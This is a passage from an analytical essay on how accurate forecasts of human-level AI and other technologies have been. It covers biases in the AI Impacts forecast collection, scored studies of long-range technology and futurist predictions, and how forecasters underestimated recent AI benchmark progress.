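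AI Impacts then recorded one or two years for each forecast, instead of a single best guess. The first is the year by which the forecaster implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist, and the second is the year until which they implied that it was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second year, 2080, because the forecaster did not say when AI would come.

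| Reading | Forecasts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single year | original 95 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's single year | revised 65 | 2030 | 2046 |
| Less likely than not until | revised 65 | 2033 | 2067 |
| More likely than not by | revised 65 | 2037 | 2067 |

How people read the forecasts changes the median by only seven years. The means are almost useless. Grace (2015) notes in *Update on all the AI predictions* that one person predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 3012, and that forecast alone adds about 15 years to an average of 65.

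The new readings can also mislead. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the "more likely than not by" date is 3000, even if the speaker expects it by 2050. The dates in this column are therefore upper limits on the dates people expected.

Six forecasts made before 1980 were unusually optimistic, all with horizons shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. This assumes the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful because they came from such a small circle of people. Michie's 1972 poll covered about ten times as many people, who were apparently less optimistic than the six forecasters, so the early forecasts reflect who published more than what the field believed.

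Later forecasters were not noticeably more cautious than earlier ones. Forecasts made before and after 2000 placed machine intelligence a similar number of years ahead, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Who got into the collection

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by source. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three groups account for 46 forecasts, or 71%. Muehlhauser says that 29 forecasts remain, but the number must be 19.

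Kruel's interviews were more like a poll than a set of independent publications, because he asked everyone roughly the same questions within about a year. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI's contractors also collected the forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was among the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found a fairly different set of forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, though their quality varied.

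The mix of forecasters affects the result because the groups expected different dates. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median year by which forecasters considered AI more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six other people. AGI researchers made 13 of these 41 forecasts, so they influenced the result far more than their share of the field would justify.

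AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people who expect AI soon are more likely to make it their career, and that those who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on that. If so, AI researchers would be more optimistic than other people even if their training had taught them nothing about when AI will arrive. AI Impacts thinks this could bias the collected forecasts by decades, but acknowledges that AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* adds a third possible explanation, the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

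The same problem affects forecasts by the heads of today's AI companies, who have a strong interest in the field. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* tries to reduce it by also looking at surveys of AI researchers in general. But it warns against ignoring the company leaders, who were too optimistic but have still been among the most accurate about recent progress.

### Why short forecasts reach print

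Even within one group, people who expect AI early have more reason to publish their predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects AI in ten years will worry and talk about it more than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers also prefer alarming books. And if ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while those who expect it later may leave it out.

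Collectors can add to the bias. Kurzweil and Kapor took opposite sides of a bet about 2029, but the collection included only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. It also included several forecasts of 70 years from a group that had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but left out everyone who chose the other two answers. If the first option had been "within 40 years", the same method would have produced a cluster at 40. AI Impacts tried to remove such cases.

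To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with polls of similar people. The AI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 in AI researchers' public statements. The median at the 2009 AGI conference was 2040, compared with 2033 in public statements. Bainbridge's 2005 survey had the largest gap, with a median of 2085 compared with 2062. The AGI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a median date two years earlier than the comparable statements, and three other polls fell within the expected range. AI Impacts concluded that public statements predict dates roughly a decade earlier than polls do, although its page on publication bias gives the difference as less than a decade.

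The direction of the difference between statements and polls is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison counts Kruel's interviews twice, as statements and as a poll. The figure of 2062 for people outside AI is also questionable, because the same page gives 2101 for such people's statements since 2000. Using 2101 would reverse the biggest gap, making Bainbridge's respondents 16 years more optimistic than the people who made statements.

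### Does "always twenty years away" mean that experts know nothing?

A group that says "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 gets at least two of its three forecasts badly wrong, but its members may still have been well informed. Suppose human-level AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of being made in any given year. The chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. Someone who knew these odds exactly would give a median wait of twenty years in 1960, and again in 1980 and 2000 if nobody had made the discovery by then. In 1960, the chance that nobody would make it by 2020 would be one in eight.

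The example assumes that researchers see no advance signs of the discovery. If they were making steady progress toward a known goal, the expected wait should shrink, and a group that kept saying "twenty years" would be ignoring its own results. A constant horizon therefore counts more against forecasters who extrapolate computing power than against those who think a major idea is missing.

The data does not clearly show a constant horizon. The median in the revised collection was 30 years, not 20. Some individual forecasters' horizons have also changed. Kurzweil's, for example, has shrunk from 30 years to three because he has kept his predicted date of 2029.

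Round numbers may also explain part of the peak. Of the 65 forecasts, 23 come from interviews in 2011 or 2012, when a forecast of 2030 or 2035 fell into the 16-to-25-year range. Selection bias could produce a similar peak, because people who expect machine intelligence to be a century away have little reason to publish a forecast.

Disagreement between forecasters is better evidence against their skill. If two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more, whenever machine intelligence arrives. The median of many poor forecasts can still be useful if some are too early and others too late. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) makes this point, while accepting that individual forecasts are often off by many decades. But the median does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share, and the collection probably has one toward early dates.

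Some of the disagreement is about what "human-level AI" means rather than when it will arrive. Grace found that some people meant a nearly perfect copy of a human being, while others meant software that could do a person's job more cheaply. Some required consciousness, and some counted a machine regardless of its cost.

### When experts are good at forecasting

Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument that doesn't depend on the collection. They used research by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on the kinds of task in which experts become skilled. The table shows how the main conditions from this research apply to forecasts of human-level AI.

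| Experts tend to do well when | Forecasts of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| they quickly learn whether they were right | most forecasters never find out |
| they repeat the same task many times | the machine arrives only once |
| they can divide the problem into parts | possible, but many forecasters did not try |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | partly, for example with computing trends |
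| people expect and accept some errors | yes |

Feedback matters most for forecasting skill. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an AI researcher who made a prediction in 1970 couldn't check it until the predicted date had passed, and by then might have retired. Years of building AI programs give researchers feedback on how to build programs, but not on how to forecast progress.

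Forecasters have a better chance of being right if they break the problem up, make shorter-range predictions that they can check, or build a model and test it on existing data. Psychologists have often found that a simple formula predicts better than the experts who supplied its inputs. Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that models are also preferable to expert judgement for predicting AI. Kurzweil's chess forecast fits this advice well, because he extrapolated ratings that anyone could check. Good, by contrast, offered his 1962 date as a guess "for what it is worth".

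Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also doubt that technical experts have special authority in forecasting AI. They argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technology keeps accelerating. Computer scientists have no special training in the history of technology, so Fisher and Severini want a wider range of people to count as experts. Their argument is fair for predictions about AI's effects on society, which are their main subject. It is less convincing for predictions of a date a few years ahead, which depend much more on what the next systems can do.

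Armstrong and Sotala rightly concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI, whether near or distant. These findings are not a reason to expect AI later, because a skeptic who says it will take a hundred years has had no more feedback than an optimist who says ten.

### Steady work and new ideas

Some predictions are easier because they only require estimating how long a known kind of work will take. Armstrong and Sotala call this work "grind" and contrast it with "insight", an idea that nobody has had yet. Project managers are often good at estimating grind, at least on projects other than their own. Even for video games, which involve a lot of creative work, predicted release dates are usually too optimistic but not absurd. Moore's law is perhaps the best example, because the efforts of thousands of engineers add up to a fairly regular improvement in chips.

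It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Mathematicians, for example, seldom predict when someone will prove a major conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala cited the Riemann hypothesis, and thought a proof was probably not close because the conjecture was so old. AI is harder still, because mathematicians at least knew exactly which statement they had to prove, whereas nobody could list the ideas that a human-level machine would need.

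Forecasters who used computing power to predict when AI would arrive assumed that enough work and resources would solve the whole problem. Armstrong and Sotala accept such forecasts only if the forecaster gives good reasons to think that no new insight is necessary, and they found that forecasters often did not. Predictions about scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer were among the few that convinced them. This would take an enormous amount of work, but it might not require anyone to understand how intelligence works.

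The history of deep learning fits neither category neatly. A forecaster could have used trends to partly predict that faster chips would make backpropagation more useful, but could not have predicted the transformer from trends in computing power.

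## How long-range forecasts of other technologies have fared

Nearly every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, but AI forecasters may be no worse than people who forecast other inventions. Several researchers have scored large sets of old technology forecasts and reported success rates from under 10% to over 75%. Much of the difference comes from their scoring rules.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

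In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think-tank, published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurology. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities grade each forecast. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the hundred passed, with an average grade of 2 or lower.

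This rule is strict. If seven judges gave an innovation a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed, even though almost all the judges agreed that the innovation existed.

The judges gave the best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and many uses of lasers. They gave the worst to forecasts of human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true, but fewer than about half in the other fields had. He thought this was because computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their work kept the trend going.

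Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser (2016) reasons in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they must therefore have given each innovation on the main list more than 83%. Someone who gave all hundred a 90% chance and got 45 right would have an average Brier score of 0.45. Giving each a 50% chance would have earned a better score of 0.25.

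### Right to within 30%

Albright's judges assessed whether an innovation had arrived by 2000, while a second group of researchers measured how close the forecast date was to the actual one. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, began this second line of work for the office of the US defence secretary. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) discusses her final report of 2012. She and her colleagues published an academic version, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013).

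A forecast counted as successful if the actual wait for the event was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the predicted wait, a margin of 30% either way. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

About 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years passed, but only 14% of those with horizons of 11 years or more did, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts a larger error. A twenty-year forecast could be off by six years and still pass, while a five-year forecast could be off by only eighteen months. The team removed forecasts with horizons above twenty years as outliers, so the 14% does not cover forecasts as long as Kahn and Wiener's.

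Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. According to New Space Economy, methods that extrapolated trends were better at timing than opinion.

The dated forecasts about chess and Go fit this pattern. Two of the six would pass the 30% rule, Kurzweil's for chess and Hsu's for Go, and both started from trends in computing. The four that fail were mostly personal judgements. But six well-known forecasts are a tiny sample, and Hsu got the date right largely for the wrong reasons.

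Open Philanthropy later paid for a longer-range follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to check at least 400 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it, because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a forecaster in 1978 expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. Mullins scored the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the permitted error was 30% of the twelve-year horizon, or 3.6 years.

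### Weapons of 2020

The most favourable of the large studies is about military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book of analysis, a US Army project and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), each grading only the subjects they knew.

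A technology counted as real if, anywhere in the world by 2020, a complete system had passed its tests, a company was selling one, or an army was using one, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. In the first group, 36 of 38 forecasts were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

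The average of 0.76 and the success rate of 14% are not directly comparable, because the two studies measured different things. Kott and Perconti treated each forecast date as a deadline, so a weapon that appeared in 1999 fulfilled a forecast for 2020, though under the 30% rule it would have been much too early. They also accepted tested prototypes and dropped forecasts that were too vague to assess. Their collection includes one forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on a gunship and another that no ground or air vehicle would have one, so one of the two was almost certain to be right.

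Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981 a panel considered 18 developments and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably knew something. However, it is often easy to predict that a specific change won't happen.

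### Two verdicts on futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurately thoughtful people predict distant technology without much research. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction, not for the accuracy of their forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and rated each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". It also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for something with no trend to go on.

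The table covers predictions with horizons of thirty years or more. The percentages in the fifth column come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and exclude ambiguous cases and near misses. The percentages in the sixth column count both as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate | Stricter rate | Hard predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
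| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected three-dimensional television in transparent cubes that would slowly revolve so that viewers could watch a ballet from every side. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and judged the overall record "fine". *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), the report on Arb's work, is similarly lukewarm.

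The programmer and blogger Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in the same year. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions correct, while Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague to score or too far in the future to check.

Luu scored predictions exactly as written, so a prediction that two things would happen failed if only one did. He also counted near misses as wrong, and did not score statements that something "may well" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong. He found that Arb had marked some such statements as unambiguously right, including a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport.

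Strictness explains only part of the gap. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above his futurists even if their near misses counted against them. Karnofsky also asked a different question, whether people can ever make surprising predictions that turn out right, and a 40% success rate is enough to show that they can. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust, and it is hard to trust the methods of someone who is wrong nine times out of ten.

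For contrast, Luu scored two people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits is a biased way to choose them. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got half of his predictions about the software industry right. The economist Bryan Caplan got all of his right, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims. Luu concluded that it helps to know a subject in detail and to regularly study one's own mistakes. In his informal check, pessimistic futurists did no better than optimistic ones. One pessimist, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

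### Why the scores are hard to use

Muehlhauser looked for a study that could show the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but found none he trusted. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he gives seven reasons why past forecasting exercises provide so little evidence.

The most common problem in checking these forecasts is vague wording. A 1964 forecast, for example, was that a central data store with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. If that means access for thousands of people, the internet's forerunners provided it early, but access for billions came decades later. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. When Mullins tested a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, her two sources gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

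Most forecasters also left out probabilities, which makes it impossible to judge their calibration. Verbal estimates are too vague to replace numbers. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote the phrase later said he meant odds of three to one against.

The scores are also hard to compare, because nobody knows how difficult the forecasts were. A forecaster can get a perfect record by making only easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A poll of ordinary educated people on the same questions, or a simple extrapolation, would have given a baseline, but the organisers of the old exercises rarely collected one. Arb has tried to rate the forecasts' difficulty since then, but its ratings depend on people guessing, decades later, what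 had once seemed obvious.

### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Because the possible answers were fixed, he could compare the experts with random guessing and with simple statistical rules. One rule assumed that each outcome would happen as often as it had in the past, and others assumed that recent changes would continue. Overall, the experts did no better than these rules and clearly worse than more elaborate statistical models.

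In Tetlock's data, which people often cite for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, experts were less accurate on longer forecasts, but Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected. On forecasts of one or two years, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, and on longer ones, mostly three to five years, by about 16. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

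Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics, where a rule based on past frequencies can draw on records of elections or budgets. Such a rule cannot be applied to the first human-level machine, because there are no past cases to count. His published results also include only a few forecasts as long as ten years, whereas the median horizon in the edited collection of AI forecasts was thirty.

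### What carries over to AI

How bad the early AI forecasts look depends on the reference class, the set of past cases they are compared with. They look ordinary beside forecasts of technology in general, since fewer than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast arrived on time, but unusually bad beside forecasts of computing, where about 80% did. However, computers for business and satellites for broadcasting already existed in 1967 and mainly had to become cheaper, whereas there was no primitive version of human-level AI to improve.

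The studies suggest that forecasters usually expect too much too soon, but the scoring exaggerates this because it counts a forecast as correct even if the technology arrived long before the deadline. The studies also leave out inventions that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of such work. The economist John Kay compared *The Year 2000* with what followed and judged that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in new materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. A field that advances faster than expected will meet almost any deadline, so the high scores for computing may partly reflect forecasts that were too cautious.

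The effect of the horizon probably applies more directly to AI forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that only about one in seven forecasts with horizons beyond ten years was roughly right, and most of the famous AI forecasts had horizons longer than that. Under their rule, the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll, about 2014, would count as roughly right only if human-level AI had arrived by about 2026.

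In AI, Kurzweil's chess forecast and Bostrom's dates for supercomputers also give some support to the view that trends are a better basis for forecasts than opinion. But a trend can be used to predict only the quantity it measures. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, and he inferred from this that people would have many of them in their homes. Forecasters who used the price of computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive made a similar inference.

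## Short-range AI forecasts scored since 2016

Most of the forecasts described so far were about events decades away and included no probabilities. Since 2016, researchers have also asked large groups of people what AI will do within months or a few years, such as how well the best system will score on a particular test. Many of these deadlines have passed, so the forecasts can be checked to see whether they were too cautious or too bold. Unlike the founders of the field, who expected too much, these forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of language, mathematics and programming.

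### A worked Brier score

In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included experts in these subjects and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

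AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% guess. If the AI systems had failed, the scores would have been excellent, at about 0.0005 and 0.007.

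One bad score is little evidence of bad calibration, but the tournament's forecasters were similarly surprised on three other tests. These were MATH, which uses problems from high-school mathematics contests; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
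|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the four surprises are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

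### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when 32 milestones, including folding laundry and writing a bestseller, would become feasible (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They counted a milestone as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers and found no overall bias, since the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Machines learned to transcribe varied accents, write simple programs and answer open-ended questions sooner than forecast. They missed the forecast dates for folding laundry, telephone banking and the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds.

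Alexander was especially impressed that the researchers had predicted AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did. But Grace and colleagues' own combined forecast was 2026. The dates probably differ because the answers were combined in different ways, so the same answers could be scored as exactly right or as three years too late.

Graders also disagree about which milestones have been achieved. *Forecasting AI Progress* counted only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by January 2022, while the forecasts implied about four. By this stricter count, the researchers were slightly too optimistic, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One of the two was beating people at a set of Atari games, which Alexander counted as not yet achieved.

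Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with 740 respondents, most of them new. By Alexander's count in 2023, nine milestones had arrived sooner than the respondents forecast and none later. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when he counted.

There is better evidence that the 2022 forecasts were too slow. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being met as early as they were. Well-calibrated forecasts of 32 milestones would produce about three such surprises. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

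Some of the other errors were about things AI had already done. The researchers thought that no program would play poker at the level of the World Series until 2027, though one had done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. The typical forecast date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

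### The surprise on MATH

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results. The best MMLU score was 44% when the contest began. The superforecasters expected 57%, and the result was 68%. The best MATH score had been about 7%. They expected 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

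The superforecasters had a published trend to rely on. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that larger models alone would not be enough. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH was even lower than the superforecasters'. The result also depended on a single model, Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022. If the contest had ended a week earlier, the forecasts would have looked much more sensible.

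Steinhardt tried again in 2022, with forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% probability to lower scores, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, so he had corrected his earlier mistake, unlike the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

Both groups in the tournament also greatly underestimated spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

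### Opposite errors in one tournament

Metaculus is a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts. It combines their answers, giving more weight to people who have been right before. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023.

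Prieto checked where each result fell within the range of values that Metaculus had forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, results should be spread evenly across that range. Taken together, the results of all 69 questions were spread evenly, but only because two errors cancelled out. AI systems improved on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare them, faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly.

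Prieto doubts that much can be learned about AI from the second group. Some of its questions concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were not very accurate either. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when forecasters put more probability close to the true value. Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of its forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those less than a year ahead.

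### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter and social media. The respondents were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
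|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
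| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed far too low and those who answered afterwards guessed about ten points too high, so the overall median was almost exactly right.

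The revenue forecast was the worst underestimate. Its starting value was several months out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, whereas it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion.

Some people also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so they were slightly too wide. For revenue, only 58% did.

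### Forecasts for 2026

In late 2025, a panel of experts predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

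A reader's comment on the article gives a reason to be cautious about treating this as five years of progress in a few weeks. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI could solve.

In April and May 2026, the same panel also forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast can still prove right only if progress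 nearly stops for the rest of the year.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. Todd also found that his own 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were too slow.

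### Where forecasters expected too much

Driverless cars are the best-known recent case of overoptimistic forecasts. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. It never launched one, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robot taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small service in one city in 2025. Both companies were selling cars and neither gave a probability, so these promises are more like the research plans of the 1980s than the survey answers.

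The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious about vehicles, expecting AI to outperform human truck drivers by 2027, which has not yet passed. The table lists other forecasts that were too optimistic about AI or its effects.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: fold laundry as well as people | about 2021 | not by 2023 |
| 2016 survey: beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | not by 2023 |
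| Metaculus: computing power and number of AI papers | faster growth | slower growth |
| 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified score | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 survey: Americans most worried about technology | 2% | about 0.6% |

Only one of these concerns a written test, and faults in the test may explain part of that miss. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so even a perfect programmer might have struggled to score 88%.

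### What an early benchmark result implies

When AI passes a test earlier than forecast, that result alone does not show how much sooner, if at all, human-level AI will arrive. Suppose someone in 2022 expected AI to pass a hard programming test in 2030 and reach human level in 2050, but AI passes the test in 2026, after four years instead of eight. If all of AI is advancing twice as fast as expected, the 28-year wait for human-level AI shrinks to 14 years and ends in 2036. If only the work needed for the test went faster, the remaining 20 years are unchanged and human-level AI arrives in 2046. If the test has little to do with general ability, the date stays at 2050.

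There are good reasons to doubt the first possibility. RE-Bench has seven separate problems with clear scores and quick feedback, whereas real AI research, as Epoch AI points out, involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which can raise the models' scores more than their general ability.

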